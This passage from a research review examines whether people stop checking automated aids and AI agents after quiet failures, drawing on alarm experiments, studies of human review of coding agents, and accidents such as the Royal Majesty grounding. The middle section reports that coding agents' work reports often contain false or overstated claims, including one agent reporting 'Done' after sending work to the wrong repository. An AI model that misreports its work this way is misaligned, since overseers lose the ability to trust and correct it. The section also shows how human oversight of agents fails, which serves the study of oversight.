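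The closest test is *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey. They trained 24 people to run a simulated process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced the aid missing faults, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the misses later monitored the alarms more carefully and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the others, and followed wrong ones about as often.

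This result counts against the hypothesis, but the experiment had only 24 participants and could have missed a moderate effect. The participants also learned that the aid had missed faults, whereas a clerk may never hear about a skipped invoice.

People became more careful about wrong diagnoses after experiencing one. Reichenbach and colleagues gave all their students a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and gave half of them another at the start. Of the students who had experienced the early failure, 4.5% followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. After the early failure, students' trust in the aid slowly recovered as it gave more correct diagnoses, but they did not start checking less.

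Students followed the aid's final wrong diagnosis about as often after 20 correct diagnoses as after five, with no significant difference between the groups. Users count silent failures they don't notice as successes, which makes the aid's good record look longer. If a longer record makes users little more likely to follow a wrong answer, a few hidden failures should add little to the risk. However, each group had only 22 students, and they used the aid for two hours, much less time than a year of working with an invoice agent.

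Together, the two experiments suggest that people learn to check for the kind of failure they have encountered. Finding one wrong payment would probably do more to make the clerk check bank details than finding a skipped invoice.

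## Whether missed alarms and false alarms change checking in different ways

An alarm can stay silent when something is wrong, or sound when nothing is. Since the early 2000s, researchers have given people alarms whose errors are mostly of one kind and recorded how people's behaviour changes. These experiments mostly found that people checked more when they knew their alarm missed problems. This is evidence against the claim that quiet failures, such as missed alarms, lead users to check less.

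### Trading misses for false alarms

Suppose the invoice agent scores how much each supplier's name and bank details differ from those on file, and flags any payment that scores above a threshold. If the threshold is low, it flags a payment to "Mueller GmbH" because the file has "Müller GmbH", but if the threshold is high, it pays a different company with a similar name without flagging the payment.

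Signal detection theory sorts decisions based on uncertain evidence into hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an aid that judges 100 events, 40 of which are real faults. The low-threshold column below uses the numbers from this example, and the high-threshold column shows what the same aid would do with a higher threshold.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
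|---|---|---|
| Hits (alarm, real fault) | 32 | 24 |
| Misses (silence, real fault) | 8 | 16 |
| False alarms (alarm, no fault) | 24 | 12 |
| Correct silences (silence, no fault) | 36 | 48 |
| Chance that an alarm is true | 57% | 67% |
| Chance that silence is right | 82% | 75% |

The aid distinguishes faults from normal events equally well in both columns. The theory measures this ability as *d′*, which is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. With the low threshold, the aid sounds for 80% of faults and 40% of normal events, so *d′* is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09. With the high threshold, the rates are 60% and 20%, so *d′* is 0.25 + 0.84, also 1.09. Raising the threshold removes 12 false alarms but adds eight misses, and the designer would need a better detector to reduce both.

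Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) report in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* that aircraft designers have generally chosen low alarm thresholds and accepted many false alarms. An agent that rarely interrupts its user has a high threshold, so the user gets fewer needless questions but also hears about fewer real problems.

### Trust in silence and response to alarms

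The distinction between reliance on an alarm's silence and compliance with its warnings comes from Joachim Meyer. He suggested it in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

A rational user would base reliance on the chance that silence is right, and compliance on the chance that an alarm is true. Misses mainly reduce trust in silence, so someone whose alarm often misses faults should keep checking the raw data, such as the gauges, and will have less attention left for other work. They should still respond immediately when the alarm sounds. Someone whose alarm often sounds for no reason should respond slowly or not at all, but has no reason to watch the gauges while it is silent.

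If Meyer is right, a clerk who learns that the agent skips invoices should check more on nights when it reports no problems.

### Thirty-two misses or thirty-two false alarms

Dixon and Wickens tested these predictions with pilots who flew a simulated drone through ten missions, searched for targets, and monitored gauges for system failures. According to Schuler, one group's aid announced ten failures and missed five more, while another's announced ten failures and raised five false alarms. A third group had a perfect aid, and a fourth had none. As the theory predicts, pilots whose aid missed failures did worse on their other tasks, and pilots whose aid raised false alarms did worse on the system failures. Some results suggested that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, but the experiment wasn't sensitive enough to establish this.

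Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a more sensitive test with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while monitoring a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key if the gauge's value left a permitted range, which changed from trial to trial. Half of the 80 trials, each 30 seconds long, contained a fault.

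The miss-prone aid announced eight of the 40 faults and never raised a false alarm. The aid prone to false alarms announced all 40 faults but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

Students with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the faults it missed. They also responded to its rare alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with a perfect aid (0.41 seconds). So misses made them trust silence less but did not slow their response to alarms. The extra monitoring made them steer worse than students with a perfect aid. They also reported a fault in 18% of normal trials, compared with 7% among students with a perfect aid.

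False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms and agreed with 35% of the false ones. They were worse at distinguishing faults from normal readings than students with the miss-prone aid or no aid. They also steered worse than the perfect-aid group, even in normal trials where the alarm stayed silent. They apparently kept looking at the gauge when the alarm was silent, though they could have ignored it because their aid had never missed a fault.

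Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The alarms may have been distracting. Students may also have been checking the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alarm faster, although their slow responses don't fit this well. The explanation most relevant to unattended agents is that people notice a false alarm immediately, whereas a miss "might not be noticed until the end of the trial, if at all". Frequent, obvious errors could make people distrust the whole aid, even when it is silent.

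The miss-prone aid was also too inaccurate for anyone to sensibly rely on it. It was silent on 72 trials, and only 40 of those (56%) had no fault. If the invoice agent skips one invoice in 50, the absence of a warning is right about 98% of the time. The experiment shows how people act when they know an aid is almost useless, but a clerk is unlikely to be in that position.

### Where the pilots looked

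The drone study by Wickens and colleagues used less extreme aids and tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots. The miss-prone aid missed three of the ten system failures and raised one false alarm, while the aid prone to false alarms missed one failure and raised three false alarms. The researchers recorded how much the pilots looked at the gauges during quiet periods and how they responded to failures while busy inspecting a target.

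| Aid | Share of time spent looking at the gauges in quiet periods | Delay before looking at the gauges when busy | Failures caught when busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19 seconds after the failure | 92% |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 4.5 seconds after the alert | 100% |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 4 seconds after the alert | 58% |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 16 seconds after the alert | 42% |

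Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges more than pilots with no aid, and still looked promptly when an alert sounded. Both results support Meyer, and the first is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Pilots with frequent false alarms were slow to look, and then appeared to spend about seven more seconds checking that the alert was true.

Every group caught every failure in quiet periods. When busy, however, pilots with the miss-prone aid caught far fewer failures, despite their extra looking, than pilots who had worked without an aid. A clerk who has learned to distrust the agent's silence might similarly check thoroughly on an ordinary morning but miss a wrong payment in the end-of-quarter rush. The percentages are imprecise because each group had only about ten pilots, with ten failures per pilot.

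### Whether false alarms are worse

Later studies mostly agree that known misses reduce reliance. They disagree about whether false alarms reduce it too.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red cue indicated that the digit was present or a green cue that it was absent. For some students, the green cues were right 90% of the time and the red cues either 75% or 95% of the time. Those whose red cues were right only 75% of the time showed no reliance on the green cues, even though these were still right 90% of the time. In the reverse test, making the green cues less accurate did not change how students responded to the red ones.

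This supports the finding that false alarms damage both kinds of trust. It does not support the explanation that false alarms are easier to notice, because the green cue was as visible as the red one and students learned after every answer whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing something more than raising a false alarm, so they stop relying on silence after any kind of error.

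Other results suggest the opposite. Schuler describes experiments by Wickens and Colcombe in which student pilots did better with a traffic alert that raised four false alarms for every miss than with one that made both errors equally often. In Schuler's own experiment, with 25 people in each of five groups, participants adjusted their response to alarms independently of their response to silence, as Meyer's theory predicts.

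Misses may affect checking more than false alarms do. Schuler combined results from earlier experiments and found that people verified an aid's output more often as it became less accurate. Checking rose more steeply with falling accuracy for silence (slope −0.90) than for alarms (−0.52), although the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.08). He also describes a study by Gérard and Manzey in which a small drop in the accuracy of silence strongly changed people's behaviour, while a similar drop in the accuracy of alarms did not. Misses can therefore make people check even when they are rarer than in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, provided people know about them.

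False alarms don't always make people ignore alarms either. Schuler summarises four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in which people often ignored an unreliable alarm when they couldn't verify it. When they could look up the evidence, they ignored far fewer alarms, even if looking took more effort. But they began ignoring alarms again when the researchers added to their other work. A clerk who gets many needless flags might therefore open the purchase order for each one on a slow day but dismiss them all on a busy day.

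### How people found out about the misses

Nearly all of these participants learned about the misses whether or not they noticed them. Dixon and colleagues flashed the screen green or red after every trial to show whether the student's response was correct. In the drone study by Wickens and colleagues, a red flash and a loud alarm went off if the pilot overlooked a failure for 30 seconds. There is no such signal when the invoice agent skips an email.

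In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, people who had experienced missed faults in training later monitored the system more carefully. To make sure that they knew about the aid's two misses, the experimenter had participants write down every fault they noticed and then told them how well they had done. When the aid next missed a fault, 18.2% of those who had experienced the earlier misses failed to respond in time, compared with 80% of those whose aid had worked perfectly in training. Both groups had received the same warning that the aid might fail, so the warning alone did little.

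By the next missed fault, the difference had almost disappeared (18.2% against 22.2%). After a single miss, the other participants had apparently learned to watch the system, probably because a neglected fault eventually pushed a reading out of its safe range, where they could see it. They responded quickly to a silent failure, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, tested what happens without feedback. They used the same cockpit simulation as the gauge experiments, with 65 students and 16 faults every ten minutes. When the alarm detected a fault, a red light came on and the student had to find the faulty gauge and reset it. As in Bagheri and Jamieson's replication, a fault the student missed disappeared after ten seconds without feedback. The alarm gave no false alarms.

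| Faults the alarm detected | Faults it missed every ten minutes | Faults caught by student and alarm together | Share of missed faults that students caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 5 | 90.70% | 70% |
| 75% | 4 | 92.46% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 2 | 93.26% | 46% |
| 93.75% | 1 | 95.83% | 33% |

The last column is derived from the others by assuming that students responded to every alarm. It suggests that students caught a larger share of the misses when misses were more common, even without feedback, though the differences in the combined totals were not significant, so the exact shares are uncertain. In three of the four groups with an alarm, the time spent looking at the gauges stayed about the same over the half hour. Students with the least reliable alarm looked at the gauges more and more, until they were looking as much as students with no alarm, and their steering got worse while everyone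 else's improved.

These students could learn about misses only by catching them. A student with the least reliable alarm caught about ten in half an hour and so had plenty of reason to keep looking. A student with the most reliable alarm caught about one miss out of three. Onnasch and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which automation handled 87%, 98% or 99.7% of faults. People caught fewer of its failures when it was more reliable, and they did not improve over three sessions of about 100 minutes each. In both studies, people checked least when silent failures were rare.

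Undiscovered misses can also mislead a user who compares two thresholds. In the example at the start, the aid makes 32 errors with the low threshold and 28 with the high one. A user who notices every false alarm but no misses would count 24 errors with the low threshold and 12 with the high one. The user would think that raising the threshold had halved the errors, when the total had fallen by only four because misses rose by eight. Similarly, if a developer sets an agent to ask fewer questions, its users may conclude that it has become more reliable.

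The hypothesis could still be true despite these experiments if users don't discover the missing work, because they are then responding to apparent success. It could also be true if they discover it but consider it harmless. None of these experiments tested that second possibility, because they varied how often the alarm missed faults, not how much harm each miss did. Dixon and colleagues, for example, paid bonuses for good performance, so students had a reason to care about every fault. A clerk might learn much less from a late fee of a few dollars.

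It is also unclear how long the extra checking lasts. Schuler describes an experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people classified underwater vessels with an aid whose accuracy changed. Participants' use of the aid fell more when its accuracy dropped than it rose when its accuracy improved. This suggests that distrust outlasts the errors that caused it, but the evidence covers only the length of one experiment.

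### An alarm reports, but an agent also acts

These experiments on alarms can show only a limited amount about the clerk. An alarm signals a problem and a person then decides what to do and fixes it, whereas an agent makes the decision and carries it out itself.

In most of the alarm experiments, one look at the gauge reveals any fault, whether or not the alarm has sounded. Someone who checks more because of misses is therefore protected against both misses and false alarms. The clerk, however, has to look in different places to find a skipped invoice and a misdirected payment. Bahner and colleagues tested something closer to the clerk's situation, an aid that both raised alarms and recommended repairs. Participants who had experienced missed alarms looked up about a third more information than the others while the aid was silent, but 74% of all participants still followed its wrong diagnosis.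 In an earlier study by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, wrong diagnoses in training made people verify later diagnoses more thoroughly, but not monitor the system more while the aid was silent.

A wrong payment also differs from a false alarm. A person can check a false alarm and dismiss it before anything happens. When the agent pays the wrong supplier without flagging the payment, the money has gone and the clerk has received no alarm. The alarm experiments include no equivalent to this combination of a wrong action and a missed error.

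Alarms also bring people back to the raw data. In the study by Onnasch and colleagues, even the worst alarm prompted students to check the gauges 11 times every ten minutes, and each check gave them practice reading the gauges and reminded them that faults were common. Participants in the 1993 gauge experiment had nothing to do when the automation handled a fault, which may be why they monitored it poorly even when it failed often. This explanation is tentative, since Bagheri and Jamieson's replication did not find the same result. If it holds, a clerk will learn less from the failures of an agent that pays invoices itself than from the failures of software that only flags invoices, because the clerk has no reason to open the documents when the agent succeeds.

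## What people catch when they review an agent's work

Unlike most participants in the alarm experiments, someone who reviews an agent's work first has to decide what to look at. Studies from 2026 show that people often check the wrong thing and refuse few of the dangerous commands an agent asks them to approve.

### Thirty-six programmers and a check that passed

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular users of AI, then ran an experiment in which 36 people used a coding agent to write short Python functions. Each person did six tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and visibly failing code for the third.

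Participants had to pass a set of automatic checks before handing in a task. The silently defective code passed these checks, but the visibly failing code did not, and a comment pointed to the problem. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

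In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). The table tracks these defects through the steps that usually led to a repair.

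| Step | Defects that reached it | Defects missed because the person got no further |
|---|---|---|
| The person checks something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 | 6 |
| They test a requirement that could have gone wrong | 40 | 23 |
| The test produces evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 |
| They recognise what the evidence means | 30 | 5 |
| They repair the defect | 26 | 4 |

Participants resolved the other two defects without a targeted test.

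Most of the users who missed the defect were still checking the agent's work, whereas the hypothesis is about users who stop checking. Of the 43 misses, six involved no extra checking and 23 involved a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Five of those who checked produced output that showed the defect but did not see what it meant.

For the invoice clerk, this lowers *d*, the chance that a check catches a wrong payment. The worked example assumed 80%. If *d* is 39% and one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a $2 check that could save $10,000 is still worth making, but it saves an average of $3.90 instead of $8. If a caught payment saves only $500, checking is worth the money only when at least about one payment in 100 is wrong, instead of one in 200.

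The 39% is an average over six very different defects. Nine of 12 people resolved the defect involving refunds, but only one of 12 resolved a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. People with more skill in the underlying work resolved more of their silent defects. Beginners in Python resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a clerk who gets better at using the agent may not get better at finding its mistakes.

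### Confident and wrong

Asking reviewers whether they are sure reveals very little about whether they missed a defect. After each task, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on the timetable task, which 11 of 12 people got wrong, was 4.08, about the same as the 4.13 average for all the silent defects.

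Asking people how thoroughly they checked was more useful, but only for comparing ratings from the same person. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught.

People also spent longer on the defects they resolved than on those they didn't, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of the extra time probably went to repairing the defects after finding them. People also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A firm that counts clicks could therefore easily misjudge how careful its clerk is.

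### The task after a visible failure

Participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it, so overall the visible failure made no difference. Dissanayake and colleagues had expected it to make people check the next task more carefully.

Timing seemed to matter, however. When the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When a correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9%). Together these make 13 of 35 (37%), so one of the published counts must be off by a task. The second group had only six people. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty, but they call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

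The size of the drop is another reason to doubt that a visible failure makes people alert and one success undoes it. If the alertness had just worn off, detection should have returned to about 39%, the rate among people who met the silent defect first. It fell far below that, which suggests that chance or something about those six people contributed. The 39% is also an imperfect baseline, because each participant went through the same order twice and so had already seen a visible failure by the second round.

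If the effect is real, Thursday's error message would make the clerk check Friday's payments more carefully but would make little difference the following week. Reichenbach and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect, but their students had already experienced the kind of failure they later had to catch. A programmer who sees an automatic check fail learns that the agent makes mistakes, but not what a mistake looks like when the check passes.

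Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three solutions. Participants' success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. One participant, who had expected all three to be right, said the result "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

Participants checked about as often in the second round, adding their own checks to 91% of the silently defective tasks, compared with 92% before. But they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Practice may explain some of this improvement, because there was no group without feedback for comparison. Still, the result is consistent with the alarm experiments, in which people who found out about silent failures became better at catching them. The clerk does not find out about such failures unless somebody audits the ledger.

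### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Coding agents often ask permission before running a command, which gives the user a chance to stop a wrong action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people used that chance. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

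The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), far less often than Anthropic's automated reviewer did. They refused it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work. The testers worked in a test environment that contained none of their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a file was deleted. Their *L* was close to zero, and reading each command only delayed the end of a paid task.

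The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect which people were still being tested. Only people who reached 50 requests could see a dangerous command that late, and they may have clicked through fastest from the start. Fatigue or habit is the more obvious explanation, and it fits the single-failure gauge experiment, where people did worse late in the session.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures while announcing that its automated reviewer would replace permission requests by default, which lets its agents work longer without stopping. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) readily believed that people stop reviewing when they are asked to click "OK" every few steps. He wanted independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions.

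People did much better than Anthropic's testers in a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players approved or refused an agent's commands under time pressure, and over more than 40,000 plays they caught about two-thirds of the dangerous ones. But the game had warned them, and about a third of the commands they saw were dangerous, while Anthropic's testers had no warning and saw only one dangerous command.

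The game's players missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the machine. They missed 65% of requests to run a script with the harmless name "analyze", even though the log just above the request showed that the script sent data to an outside server. Many players avoided danger by refusing too many commands. Just over a third caught every threat, but only a fifth did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five.

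As far as Anthropic describes it, the agent in its study did not first fail silently. If habit caused the decline, a long run of safe requests was enough to produce it. That supports the idea that people review less carefully after apparent success, but it gives no reason to think that silent inaction adds to the effect.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

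An approval rate of 97% is weak evidence about how carefully people review, because nearly all commands are harmless. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 real coding sessions and found that about 0.3% of the agents' actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands. A reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.7% of actions, and one who never looked would approve 100%. A 97% rate could therefore come from a careful reviewer or from a careless one who sometimes refuses for other reasons.

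The 39% shows that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them. But it doesn't measure how many errors they catch either, since a developer who prefers a different approach may reject a sound plan.

People's settings are stronger evidence that they avoid reviewing commands. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically. Many of these rules allow any Python program, for example, and a Python program can do almost anything.

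### Neglect or better-targeted supervision

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

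Experienced users may have become careless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time, as a sign of weakening judgement. Anthropic thinks it more likely that experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead watch for trouble and step in when they see it.

The rise in interruptions is only weak evidence for Anthropic's reading. Users who approve everything in advance can object only by interrupting, because they have no chance to refuse individual actions. Experienced users approve in advance more often, so they would interrupt more even if they disagreed with the agent no more than new users do. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that software is unusually easy to test.

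In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were present to notice a stalled agent, and half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. An invoice agent running unattended overnight has nobody there to interrupt it. The study also can't show how many errors users let pass, because it counted only interruptions.

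Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, also supports targeted supervision. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Those with more expertise in the task delegated more, with an expert's prompt typically setting off 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice's. Yet when a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices.

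People can therefore delegate more without supervising badly. But the comparison is partly circular, because a language model judged users' expertise partly by what they asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it. Passing tests also counted as evidence of success, so much of the work in which Dissanayake and colleagues planted silent defects could have counted as successful.

People probably neglect individual commands and give more attention to plans and results. That is sensible for most commands, but they can catch a rare wrong action only if it shows up in the plans or results they read.

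### The plan, the tests and the summary

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 people in July and August 2025, including the developers who treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for an agent's work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and did most of their checking afterwards. They then faced large amounts of code they had not written, and had to review it again each time the agent changed something.

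The developers relied on the plan and on passing tests, and skimmed summaries, function names and lists of files for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they trusted the agent. One developer said of an unfamiliar library, "I never used it, so yes you are right!"

How much developers checked also depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which fits the second reading. But the developers were experienced and 12 worked at the researchers' own company, so they may not represent people who supervise agents elsewhere. The interviews also recorded what developers said they did, without testing what they missed.

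Each shortcut misses some errors. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study passed the automatic checks by design, so a reviewer relying on those checks would miss all of them. Reading an agent's plan won't reveal actions that the agent took without planning them.

An agent's final report is a poor way to find such an action. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, the report mentioned about one action in eleven. Any summary has to leave most things out, but these reports omitted about as much in sessions that later needed human correction as in those that didn't, so the amount omitted gave no warning of trouble. The reports also resembled the original plan more closely when the agent had departed further from it. A user who approved the plan and then read a report that matched it could therefore be reassured in the very sessions where the agent had done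 something else. Language models did part of the matching, so the figures are approximate.

The claims a report does make may also be wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). Some of the unsupported claims would do little harm.

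In a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, 69% of the claims overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The user found out only because the original request still showed a conflict. A developer who relied on the tests and the summary would have had no reason to check that request.

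Yang and colleagues found that dealing with such a discovery took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of work by the agent, although half the cases took less than six minutes.

### When the error is something missing

Little of this research separates missing work from wrong work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which studied people supervising a web-browsing agent, gives one small example of missing work. A participant wanted garlic puffs and fries with a pizza. The agent logged that it had put three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. An agent makes the same kind of error when it reports an invoice as posted but the ledger has no entry.

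The same researchers tried to help people find errors by listing each task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. In a test with 12 people, this display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, which is much like judging the work by its plan.

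*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) offers a more direct comparison. People judged AI reasoning that contained different kinds of error. They overlooked the error and still relied heavily on the reasoning in 27.5% of trials when a step was missing, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented content. This fits the feature-positive effect, people's difficulty in learning from absence. But a missing step may also bother readers less because they can often fill it in themselves, which a clerk can't do with a missing payment.

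People supervising an agent live can do better. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested them on web pages designed to manipulate users, for example through hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they were supervising an agent. They often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page. In the same way, the clerk might follow each payment closely and never see the email that the agent skipped.

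### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varies how often an agent silently leaves work undone and then measures whether people catch its wrong actions, and no newer study appears to do so. Dissanayake and colleagues varied whether a defect was visible, and Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command after a series of ordinary requests.

Two studies come close to addressing one half of the question. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent failed to remind 56 of 150 participants that a message would disclose information they had marked as sensitive. A missed reminder was associated with trust about 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale, whereas the hypothesis would predict that such failures have little effect on people. But lower trust doesn't always lead to more checking, and the study did not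 test whether these participants caught a different error. Mittal and colleagues asked users what longer-term changes they had made, or would make, after each kind of failure, which shows their intentions rather than what they would catch.

Even with the right conditions, Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment would be too small to answer the question, but Anthropic's would be large enough. If working with an agent that silently skips tasks halved the share of dangerous commands people refuse, from 13.6% to 6.8%, researchers would need roughly 310 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A pool of 1,053 testers would be enough for all three groups in the experiment outlined earlier for invoice clerks.

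## Accidents that followed a quiet failure

No experiment has followed people from the first quiet failures they encountered to a serious error months later, but accident investigators can sometimes reconstruct such a sequence from recordings, logs and testimony. In three well-documented accidents, an instrument stopped working properly without a clear warning. In two more recent incidents, AI agents deleted data. Parts of the hypothesis appear in these cases, but none of them clearly shows that silent inaction led someone to stop checking for a different kind of error.

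### Thirty-four hours on an estimated position

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The autopilot then stopped correcting for wind and current. The next evening the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles off course. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

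The official US investigation, the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), says the receiver gave the crew two signals, a one-second chirp and the letters "SOL" and "DR", which stayed on its small screen for the rest of the voyage. The screen was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat. The receiver could also have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

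As a safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and compass readings, the two positions were almost identical and the alarm did not sound.

The officers still plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. The chart therefore agreed with the electronic map however far the ship had drifted. A clerk who compares an agent's summary with the agent's own log is making the same kind of check.

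The ship also carried Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, which showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. that day and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because at about 7:20 p.m. he mistook a buoy the ship was passing for another one 15 miles away. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

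Other checks failed for different reasons. Someone had left the depth alarm at zero, its harbour setting, instead of the usual three metres. That setting might have warned the crew up to 40 minutes before the grounding. The chief officer misidentified the buoy partly because it appeared on radar when and where he expected the right one, and glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. When lookouts reported unexpected lights and then blue and white water ahead, the second officer did nothing about either.

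Earlier GPS failures had been obvious. When reception was poor, the map on the radar display jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded. These episodes generally lasted a few minutes. The company moved the antenna in February 1995 to prevent them, and the crew then complained much less.

According to the NTSB, the officers may have come to depend on the alarm instead of looking at the receiver's screen. They may also have decided, after three and a half years of reliable service, that they didn't need a second source of position. If they did depend on the alarm, earlier GPS failures contributed to the accident because they had set it off, and the crew had learned to take silence as a sign that the GPS was working. Similarly, a clerk who gets a clear message whenever the invoice database is down may assume that the agent would also report a skipped invoice.

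### A loss of power that looked normal

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed just short of a runway at Amsterdam. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport* (2010) traced the accident to the left one of the plane's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. It showed −8 feet when the plane was at about 2,000 feet.

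The altimeter system did not recognise the error, and this quiet failure led to a wrong action by the autothrottle, which controls engine power. The autothrottle kept using the false height and reduced power to idle, as it would just before touchdown. The autopilot was using the correct height from the right-hand altimeter and raised the nose to keep the plane on its descent path, so the plane lost speed.

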